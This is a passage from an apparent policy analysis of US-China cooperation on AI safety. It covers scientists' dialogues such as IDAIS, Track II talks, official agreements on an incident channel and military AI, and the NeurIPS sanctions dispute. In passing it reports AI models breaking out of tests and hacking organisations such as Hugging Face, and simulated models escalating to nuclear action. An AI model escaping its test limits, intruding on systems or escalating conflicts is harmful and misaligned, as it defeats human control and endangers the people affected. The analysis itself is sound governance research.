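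Outsiders, and even most Chinese officials, find it hard to see how the leaders reach such decisions. In an interview published by the Wilson Center (2016), the diplomat Sha Zukang said that in 1995 China settled its position on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty almost at the last minute, when its delegation was already in New York. Until then, the officials working on the subject did not know what the position would be. American scientists who came home with an encouraging private remark from a Chinese colleague may therefore have learned very little about what China would do.

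The dialogue between the US academy's committee and the Chinese group had *no visible effect* on China's decision to sign the test ban in 1996. China would probably have signed without it, to protect its reputation and because it had completed its tests. The verdict would be *changed the timing or feasibility* if Zhu's reports to the Central Military Commission showed that the commission's members had dropped an objection after hearing an American argument. Pugwash also had *no visible effect* on Chinese policy between 1957 and 1960. Three years after Zhou Peiyuan's last conference, China condemned the 1963 test ban, which Pugwash later claimed as a success.

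## What have meetings of AI scientists changed so far?

Leading computer scientists from China and the West have met five times since October 2023, in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), to discuss how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They see the nuclear talks of the Cold War as a precedent, and wrote in a March 2024 statement from Beijing that "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". There is stronger evidence in the nuclear record that coordination between governments helped than that coordination between scientists did.

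Pugwash often avoided publicity, but IDAIS publishes a signed statement after each meeting, so it is easy to compare what the scientists asked for with what governments later did. Finding out why governments acted as they did is much harder, because most of their files on AI will probably stay closed for years.

### Five statements

Four people founded the series. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, was the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, joined them at the second meeting. According to IDAIS, the Safe AI Forum, which supports the meetings, takes no money from companies' AI laboratories.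 But people at such companies, including the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and a researcher at the American developer Anthropic, have signed some of the statements.

| Meeting | Date | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Bans on AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
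| Venice | September 2024 | International emergency agreements and institutions, safety guarantees for advanced systems, research on verification |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Compulsory safety tests, "red lines" that outsiders can verify, research on systems that are safe by design |
| London | April 2026 | Joint efforts to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological attacks |

The first four statements were largely about AI systems escaping human control, and their remedies would have restricted the leading laboratories in both countries. The signatures probably did little to restrain anyone. Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing statement, which drew a red line at AI improving itself without human approval. By November 2026, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". That goal may be compatible with the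 statement if humans approve the training, but the company was clearly moving towards the red line.

When the scientists met at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, they turned to people who use AI to attack others. Their declaration appears in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They predicted that within a year, criminals and terrorists with minimal resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that had previously required a state. They expected biological attacks to follow more slowly. They mentioned loss of control only near the end, where they said the trouble with cyberattacks should serve as a warning about it and other later risks.

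The scientists' requests also became more practical. They asked governments to test models for dangerous abilities, share warnings of AI-enabled attacks across borders, and require DNA synthesis laboratories to screen their orders. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

The change probably had two causes. First, the danger had become more immediate. The signers wrote that AI could already find exploitable flaws in every major operating system and browser. The second cause is political, since the US and Chinese governments can both oppose terrorists without giving up anything to each other. If they now cooperate against such attacks, it will be hard to credit the scientists, because they asked for something both governments already had reason to want.

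In a more demanding request, the London signers asked governments and developers to set thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities. A model that crossed one would need testing and perhaps a delayed release, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". About six weeks later, President Trump signed an order on advanced models that instead made government access voluntary. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), developers may give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

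The scientists have had better access to officials in China. After the Beijing meeting they presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. They met senior officials again after the Shanghai meeting. But enthusiasm at a meeting is weak evidence of a policy change, and Chinese officials were also polite to Wolfgang Panofsky in 1988.

### Security experts in neutral countries

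Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) convene one of the longest-running. It began in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Two private foundations funded the meetings, which took place in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). The participants are specialists in technology and national security, and some of the Americans are former senior government officials.

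The teams soon found that they did not share definitions of basic terms, which made it hard to tell whether they disagreed. They compiled a glossary and published it in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told China Daily that the exercise was also about "understanding why we define things differently". This is useful preparation for a negotiation, although the glossary commits neither government to anything.

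Other groups focus on narrower topics. In May 2024 American and Chinese experts held a closed meeting in Thailand. One American participant, Shanahan, told DefenseScoop (2024) that autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command were good reasons for such unofficial talks. Participants in a dialogue on the digital economy discussed semiconductors at its eighth round, held in Beijing in October 2025, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). According to IST's *Ahead of Beijing*, American specialists travelled to Shanghai and Beijing to explain how intelligence analysts' methods could help detect early signs of losing control of an AI system.

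### Who writes the reports

Governments can also learn about AI risks from three large scientific documents. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Britain asked Bengio to chair it. About 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated experts to advise on the first full edition, published in January 2025. Bengio and the writers decided what it contained, and no government had to approve the wording, whereas governments do have to approve the wording of the summaries of climate reports.

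The Singapore Consensus came out of an April 2025 conference that Singapore's government supported. About a hundred researchers from universities, companies and public institutes, including American and Chinese ones, agreed on a list of priorities for safety research. The organisers, who included Bengio, Russell and Zhang, chose whom to invite. The document is about what scientists should study, so governments would have to do much less to follow it than to follow the IDAIS statements.

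The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the most official standing of the three. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. In its first report, presented in Geneva that July, the panel estimated that AI agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

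The United States showed little interest. Tanner and colleagues report that it took part in the Geneva meeting only at working level, with a White House adviser who spoke about economic growth and AI adoption. In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). China supports a central role for the UN but has also been building its own body. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed.

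Participants at a private forum in July thought international discussions of AI risk were converging, partly because the Safety Report and the UN panel's report covered similar issues. But Bengio chaired the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, helped to organise the Singapore conference and co-founded IDAIS. Agreement among these four projects is therefore weaker evidence of convergence than agreement among four unconnected groups would be. It does suggest that AI safety has something like an epistemic community in Haas's sense, with aims of its own.

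Governments do not fully share those aims. Before the Geneva meeting, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put building countries' capacity to use AI first, while most other groups put safety first.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but produced no joint statement. Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments held no further official talks on AI safety for about two years.

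After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the idea came up in Beijing but the governments did not formalise it then. The talks became more concrete on 20 September, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

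Days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two announcements side by side, and they are almost identical. The White House text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The White House had said that China agreed to use this term, but the Chinese text says "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that neither government explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other.

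Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first commitment could cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to begin an attack. China's short published account of the meeting does not clarify which they agreed to. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

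### Did Track II produce the nuclear statement?

The best candidate for influence is the Lima statement of 2024, in which Biden and Xi endorsed human control of nuclear launches. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had discussed the subject for years, and its two teams had found that they agreed on this point, among others. Brookings (2025) noted that the presidents' endorsement came afterwards. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* goes further and says that five years of these discussions laid the groundwork for the decision.

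American officials did not need the dialogue to persuade them, because the United States had already committed to keeping humans in the decision to use nuclear weapons in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. In November 2023, before Biden met Xi in California, the China specialist Bonnie Glaser told Breaking Defense (2023) that the White House wanted to engage China on limiting AI in nuclear command. It is unclear what Chinese officials believed and whether the dialogue changed their views. Nobody has published a Chinese document from before the Lima meeting that would show this.

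Ideas from the dialogue could plausibly have reached the leaders, but this is undocumented. Former American officials could easily have briefed their successors, and Tsinghua's experts may have reported to theirs. In April 2024 Brookings wrote that the two teams would support both governments, but it has not published a memo, a draft or an official's recollection showing that the leaders' text came from the dialogue. The conveners are the main witnesses, and like Millionshchikov with his list of treaties, they have an interest in showing that the meetings were worthwhile.

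Another, simpler explanation is that the American government wanted the statement and China gave up very little by agreeing to it. Another expert told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The statement has no means of verification and does not cover AI that only analyses warnings of an attack, although a bad warning could lead a human to make a terrible decision. The two governments had also discussed nuclear command through official channels in 2024.

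Biden and Xi would probably have agreed to much the same sentence without the dialogue, perhaps somewhat later. On present evidence, the dialogue had *no visible effect* on the sentence. The verdict would rise to *changed the timing or feasibility* if Chinese papers from 2024 showed that officials had objected to the principle and dropped their objection after hearing from Tsinghua's experts.

### Did scientists ask for the incident channel?

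Scientists had asked for something like the incident channel before Bessent proposed it. In Venice in 2024, they recommended international agreements and institutions to prepare for AI emergencies. In London in April 2026, they called information-sharing arrangements between the leading AI countries "essential". Around the time of the May summit, a scholar at Tsinghua's CISS also suggested that the two governments set up ways to communicate about AI incidents.

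However, no public document connects any of this to Bessent. His officials could have borrowed the idea of a hotline from the Cold War rather than from work on AI safety. The proposal came from the Treasury because Trump's June order had put the department in charge of a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity, and because Bessent was already negotiating with He Lifeng on economic matters.

AI incidents that summer gave both governments a stronger reason to act. In July a swarm of OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic later found that its own models had broken into three organisations that month. Google's Gemini and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also acted outside the limits of their tests, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). A government that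 detects such an intrusion may not know whether a foreign state ordered it, and a phone call could prevent a dangerous mistake. These incidents may well explain why the talks produced an incident channel in September, though they happened too late to explain the agreement in May to hold talks.

Some of the best-known appeals came too late to have caused Bessent's proposal, which he announced on 20 September. On 23 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council for a global alert system, and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked it for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Bengio told the same session that AI should remain "under our control". Roytburg noticed that Xi used very similar language at the White House the next day, but according to Tsinghua CISS, Xi had already called for AI to be "always under human control" in a speech in Shanghai in July.

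The scientists therefore had *no visible effect* on the decision to create the channel. This rating would be higher if Treasury papers were found to have drawn on the Venice or London proposals.

They could still affect how it works. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at CISS, told Lim and Kok that the two sides would need named contacts, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents. Classifying incidents is partly a technical problem, and experts have solved similar ones for other agreements. Companies will also have to be involved, since they are likely to be the first to know when one of their models has escaped.

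Even a well-designed channel may go unused. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

### A warning in the party's journal

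On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an essay on global AI governance under the name Qing Yuan. According to the essay, frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay also warns that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative.

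This sounds very much like the scientists at IDAIS, who wrote in Shanghai in 2025 that some AI systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. But the essay does not mention IDAIS, any other dialogue, any of the three scientific reports or any individual scientist. It cites Xi's speech of July 2026 as its authority and calls it a fundamental guide.

A commentary published on *Qiushi*'s website on 24 July offers a better clue. OpenAI had just disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and the commentator asked whether AI could escape human control. The commentary quotes Hinton's estimate, given at a public conference in Shanghai in 2025, of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of losing control of AI completely. It also quotes the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears are exaggerated. Sheng Wei and Zhou Luming edited the commentary and also planned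 the shorter version of the essay that the website published on 27 November. At least some of the journal's staff therefore knew Hinton's argument well before the essay came out.

The most likely explanation is that the attack in July made the danger seem real, Xi's speech made it safe to discuss, and scientists had already supplied the ideas. Hinton had been in Shanghai for the IDAIS meeting that same week in 2025, and he and the others had met senior Chinese officials. There is no documented link between those meetings and the essay. The website quoted a public statement by Hinton, which its editors could have read in the news.

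The warning is also a small part of the essay, which spends more time on poor countries' lack of access to AI and on export controls imposed by countries it does not name. Qing Yuan suggests starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, whereas the London signers had wanted governments to start with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The essay does not call for slower AI development. Some readers think it expresses the journal's own view, not a change in policy.

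### The diplomats' doubts

People who have negotiated with China are less hopeful about AI talks than people who attend Track II meetings. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, described a survey of the two groups in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026. Seven respondents were former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other six were involved in Track II work on AI safety. Kimmel asked them to rate 12 possible topics for government talks from 1 to 5, first for the chance of meaningful progress and then for importance.

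Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but on nearly every topic the Track II participants thought progress was more likely than the former officials did. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk, on which the two governments had already agreed a statement, and using new AI models to find and repair flaws in open-source software.

The survey had so few respondents that the exact scores mean little. If one of the six Track II participants had rated a topic three points lower, the group's average would have fallen by half a point. Kimmel found the respondents through professional contacts and referrals, so they may not be typical of either group. The former officials were all American, so the survey cannot show what Chinese diplomats consider possible.

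The gap is still believable. The former officials had watched China suspend military and climate talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and had seen a 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets through hacking fail, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge its intentions. Track II participants meet Chinese experts who can speak more freely than officials but cannot commit their government. These participants may know more about what Chinese scientists think, but the former officials probably have a better idea of what happens to a proposal afterwards.

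When Kimmel combined the scores for progress and importance, three of the four leading topics were close to the subjects of the London declaration: chemical, biological and nuclear threats that AI could make easier, biosecurity controls on models, and risks from non-state actors. The former officials agreed that these mattered, but gave government talks on any of them at most an even chance of meaningful progress.

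## Whom do AI scientific bodies in China and the West answer to?

When Chinese and Western AI scientists reach an understanding in private, each side needs to know who could overrule the other. Chinese scientists usually have to consider the Communist Party or a government agency, while Western scientists may be constrained more by their employers or by lawyers who advise on sanctions.

### The Chinese bodies

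The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) brings together the country's scientific societies. Officially it is a "people's organisation", a kind of body that the Communist Party leads, and the state provides most of its money. CAST pays for projects and conference travel, so Chinese scientists have good reason to avoid displeasing it.

The China Computer Federation (CCF), the professional association for computer scientists, has more freedom. Its members' delegates elect its president, and it raises much of its income from fees and conferences. But a national society in China has to register with the government and normally needs an official sponsor, which in CCF's case is CAST. CCF is therefore also state-affiliated, though fairly autonomous. Its main source of power is a catalogue of recommended conferences and journals, which many Chinese universities use to judge researchers'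 work.

The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up in 2023. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, says that the association launched in February 2025 and that its founders work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The association is a loose coalition whose members mostly depend on public money and include two research institutes with direct government ties.

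Its leaders include Andrew Yao, a co-founder of the IDAIS meetings; Xue Lan, a policy scholar; and Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American group that campaigns against building superhuman AI. In April 2026 Zeng and Xue publicly discussed the same danger with the American senator Bernie Sanders.

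The association's state ties have evidently not stopped its leaders from saying alarming things about AI in general. But China's UN ambassador had also warned the Council in July 2023 that AI could become a "runaway wild horse", so Zeng was not contradicting his government. Public criticism of a Chinese company's model or a Chinese military project would be a better test of independence. Li argues that closeness to the state gives Chinese researchers more influence at home but leaves Western partners unsure whether a co-author is expressing a personal opinion.

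### The Western bodies

Western scientific societies choose their own leaders, but some depend on governments for money. Members of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE, the two big professional associations in computing and engineering, elect their officers. Both associations get most of their money from dues, publications and conferences. The US National Academy of Sciences elects its members, but federal agencies pay for many of its studies. Britain's Royal Society elects its fellows and distributes a large government grant. Neither government can dismiss the members of its national academy, but it can withdraw funding.

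The NeurIPS Foundation runs the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, one of the three most prestigious conferences in machine learning. It is a non-profit corporation registered in California and collects registration fees and sponsorship money. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an unsigned analysis, its trustees in 2025 came mostly from American and allied institutions, including Stanford, Google, Apple and Meta. None worked for an institution in mainland China.

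That was an odd arrangement for a conference that relied so heavily on Chinese research. In 2025, China overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS and Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to a count cited by The Wire China, a business magazine.

### Four days in March

In a handbook for authors published on 23 March 2026, the foundation said that US law prohibited it from providing "services", including peer review and publishing, to anyone representing a sanctioned institution, and that it could not accept their papers. The handbook linked to a US Treasury search tool.

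The tool covered several lists with different legal effects. Americans may not do business with anyone on the list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), which the Treasury often uses against militants and drug traffickers. Another list names companies that Washington links to the Chinese military, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, but it only bars Americans from trading the companies' securities. The handbook treated everyone on any list the tool covered as banned.

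Some Chinese coverage also confused the lists. An AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) wrongly put Huawei on the SDN list.

On Wednesday 25 March, CCF called on all computer scientists in China to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it. According to *Guangming Daily*'s *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明* (2026), CCF also threatened to remove the conference from its catalogue unless the organisers promptly corrected the mistake. The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal to its members.

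By Thursday the protest had spread beyond China. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no link to any listed institution, refused to review papers that year, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). NeurIPS posted a vague first response on X.

On 27 March 2026, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) stopped taking applications for funding to attend NeurIPS, an AI conference. It also said it would no longer count NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements when researchers applied for CAST projects (CAST, *Statement*, 2026). In a commentary, CAST accused the organisers of "injecting political hegemony into academic exchange" (The Star, *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference*, 2026).

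CAST's sanction was milder than some reports suggested. It applied to projects that CAST funds, and CAST said it would still recognise the influence of a paper that a Chinese national society had fairly evaluated.

NeurIPS reversed the rule soon after CAST's statement, according to Reuters correspondent Baptista. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its legal team and said it had never meant to restrict anyone beyond what the law required.

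### Who had leverage over whom

NeurIPS had started to respond the day before CAST acted, and CCF's boycott probably did more than CAST to bring about the reversal. The 2025 conference had needed more than 20,000 reviewers and 1,600 area chairs, the senior volunteers who supervise them, and the organisers could not easily have replaced the Chinese reviewers and chairs. Researchers elsewhere were angry too, and the foundation had gone further than its own legal obligations required. It would probably have corrected the rule eventually without pressure from China, though perhaps not within four days.

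The Chinese societies won no change to the part of the rule that the foundation thought the law required. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* still bars SDNs, along with anyone the foundation "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN". Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, puts the number of Chinese entities on the SDN list at about 873. The corrected text also wrongly places the Treasury's sanctions office in the State Department, which casts some doubt on the foundation's legal advice.

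CAST kept its measures after the apology. A Chinese scientist who had served as an area chair told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers because they feared people in China would consider it "politically incorrect". National scientific bodies, including CAST, approached the organisers of Chinese conferences about making those conferences more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS 2026 organising committee, wrote, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others."

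But Chinese societies have limited control over researchers who want an international reputation. After CCF downgraded another AI conference, IJCAI, Chinese scholars still submitted more papers to it in 2026 than anyone else, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* (2026). Visa problems did more than the downgrade to keep them away.

NeurIPS has also kept some of its Chinese ties. Its organising committee includes a Peking University researcher. Liu Tieyan, who heads the Beijing Zhongguancun Academy, is due to speak in Sydney on 8 December. NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) calls him the first serving scholar from a mainland university or institute to give an invited talk at the main venue.

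### What American law can forbid

US sanctions have disrupted scientific publishing before. In 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from countries under embargo, so IEEE journals could keep reviewing work from Iran and Cuba. In 2019 the IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers after the Commerce Department put the company on a trade blacklist. The China Computer Federation (CCF) protested, the Commerce Department clarified that its export rules did not cover peer review, and the IEEE lifted the restriction.

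The Treasury has offered no similar clarification for NeurIPS. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* reports that in a 2024 settlement the Treasury accepted that, under certain conditions, letting a sanctioned person speak at a public conference was not a prohibited service. Reviewing a paper involves more work for the author's benefit, and no court has decided whether it is a prohibited service. The foundation therefore set its own rule and could change it next year.

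No American official is known to have ordered the March rule. The foundation is an independent society, but it excluded more people than the law required because it feared breaking the law. The Transmitter reported that some researchers suggested the foundation leave US jurisdiction. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, favoured holding conferences outside the United States. The main venue for 2026 was already Sydney, so a foreign venue alone does not solve the problem. Moving the foundation would help only if its new home had looser sanctions, and its American trustees and reviewers would still have to obey American law wherever they met.

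### Experts with employers

Many leading Western AI researchers work for companies. The organising committee of NeurIPS 2026 includes employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM and Meta. A professional association can elect company researchers to its committees but cannot protect them from their employers.

OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

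The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

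Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. Either way, the company decided what counted as sensitive and whether someone had disclosed too much. Whatever OpenAI intended, a researcher who depends on their salary may well be more cautious at the next international meeting.

Nuclear weapons scientists worked under stricter secrecy, and breaking it could mean prison. But their secrets belonged to the same government that negotiated the treaties, so it could declassify them when it wanted an agreement. An AI company deciding whether to disclose its secrets also has to consider its competitors and investors. Still, the dismissed researchers could publicly accuse their former employer, which would have been extremely risky for a Soviet delegate who disagreed with his instructions.

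Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, calls the wider problem an "expertise-authority gap". Xiao writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that companies, universities and specialised safety groups hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI in both countries, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis.

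### Can AI researchers do what the physicists did?

Fujimoto and Benz, two researchers at an American national laboratory, argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that diplomats cannot control military AI without technical help. They point out that inspectors under the INF Treaty used neutron measurements to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a similar-looking one that the treaty allowed. Nobody can yet examine an AI model and convince experts on both sides that it will behave safely. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to help invent ways to do this.

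AI researchers can also measure dangers, as scientists once measured fallout. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A later study of 12 newer models had similar results. Simulations are weaker evidence than strontium in children's teeth, because a model may act differently in a real crisis, but they give diplomats something specific to discuss.

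However, the physicists had an important advantage because governments owned the bombs, and a leader they persuaded could act directly. Private companies own the most advanced AI models, so a president who is convinced of a danger still has to make those companies act. The ozone treaty may be a better precedent than the nuclear treaties, because chemical companies shared what they knew about substitutes for CFCs after governments had imposed binding cuts.

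AI also has many more developers than nuclear weapons did. The Soviet Union had a few nuclear test sites, and American seismologists could put instruments around the main one. Software is easy to copy and hard to detect, and a small group can adapt a published model. The difference is smaller for the largest models, whose developers need huge numbers of advanced chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, identifies several proposals to control these chips much as governments control uranium and plutonium.

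Speed is another difficulty. The seismologists who designed the test ban's monitoring network worked for eighteen years before treaty talks began. An AI test that took as long to develop would be useless by the time anyone needed it.

Chinese and American AI researchers also have far more contact than Soviet and American physicists had in 1957. They read the same papers, use the same published models and often trained at the same universities. By one estimate, about half the papers at NeurIPS in 2025 had an author with a Chinese academic background. Pugwash was valuable partly because its participants had few other ways to meet, so another general meeting of AI scientists would probably add less than Pugwash did.

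Contact between institutions is more limited, though. Knight, in *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, found that 141 of the papers (2.7 per cent) involved collaboration between American and Chinese laboratories, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0 per cent) the year before. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who studied 1.4 million publications, found that AI partnerships between the two countries peaked in 2019. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. AI researchers may need more help talking candidly about sensitive work than meeting one another.

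Hatz accepts most of the differences between AI and nuclear weapons but still thinks the comparison is useful, because it can show what will not work. After the Second World War, for example, the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as a way to preserve American dominance. China could easily take the same view of a treaty that froze AI development while American companies were ahead.

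Fujimoto and Benz are probably right that any agreement will need AI researchers to work on verification. Whether they should lead is less clear. In 1959 every scientist at the Geneva talks on seismic detection took his own country's side, and AI researchers may side with their employers as well as their countries.

### Safety in parallel, or talks on shared risks?

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment does not expect a binding agreement soon. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he suggests that each country make its own AI safer out of self-interest and keep the other informed. He calls this "AI safety in parallel".

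Experts would share warnings of new threats and ways to test models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. The United States has more experience with this research, while China has four years of practice in registering and testing models before release. The two sides would not have to trust each other's promises. Sheehan thinks asking detailed questions quickly shows whether officials have seriously thought about a risk, and that without such contact each government will assume the other is neglecting safety.

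Xiao wants the official dialogue to work through three kinds of risk, which she takes from the International AI Safety Report:

- **Misuse by criminals and terrorists.** Governments could agree on infrastructure that nobody may attack with AI, and on voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities.
- **Malfunctions.** A joint technical group could regularly compare testing methods, release practices and incident reports.
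- **Effects on society.** The two countries could discuss protecting children, and changes in jobs and education. Xiao thinks this may be the least politically sensitive subject.

The two proposals overlap a good deal, but they differ over how the talks should affect trade and technology restrictions. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. Sheehan insists that the United States must not loosen its controls on chip exports in return for Chinese promises on safety, and that it should leave the talks if looser controls are all China wants. Xiao is asking for much less than an end to export controls, but an American official might still see delaying new restrictions as the first concession.

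Sceptics object that a good test for a dangerous ability may help someone to build it. Sheehan admits this and suggests sharing only methods that improve safety much more than capability, such as one that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. This is sensible, but nobody can measure safety or capability that precisely. Jeffrey Ding, whose research on nuclear safety Hatz discusses, found that countries need considerable trust to share complex safety technology, because explaining it may expose their own secrets.

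Better safety methods could also encourage companies to release powerful models sooner. One of the studies in Hatz's review modelled a technology race and found that investment in safety could increase the overall danger in this way, and that the danger was especially high when competitors were closely matched. This is a serious problem for Sheehan's approach, since nothing in it limits how fast either country goes. He accepts that his approach may not be enough.

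Others doubt that governments will listen. The former American officials in Jay Kimmel's survey expected little progress on most AI subjects. Li adds that the Americans who attend unofficial dialogues and the experts who brief Congress on competition with China mostly belong to separate professional circles. He proposes appointing people to carry ideas from the dialogues to the two countries' standards bodies, NIST in the United States and TC260 in China, and wants governments to hire more experts who have taken part in the dialogues.

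### Who could do the work?

Different bodies would have to carry out each proposal, and the best-known scientific societies are often not the right ones.

| Proposal | Bodies that could carry it out | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
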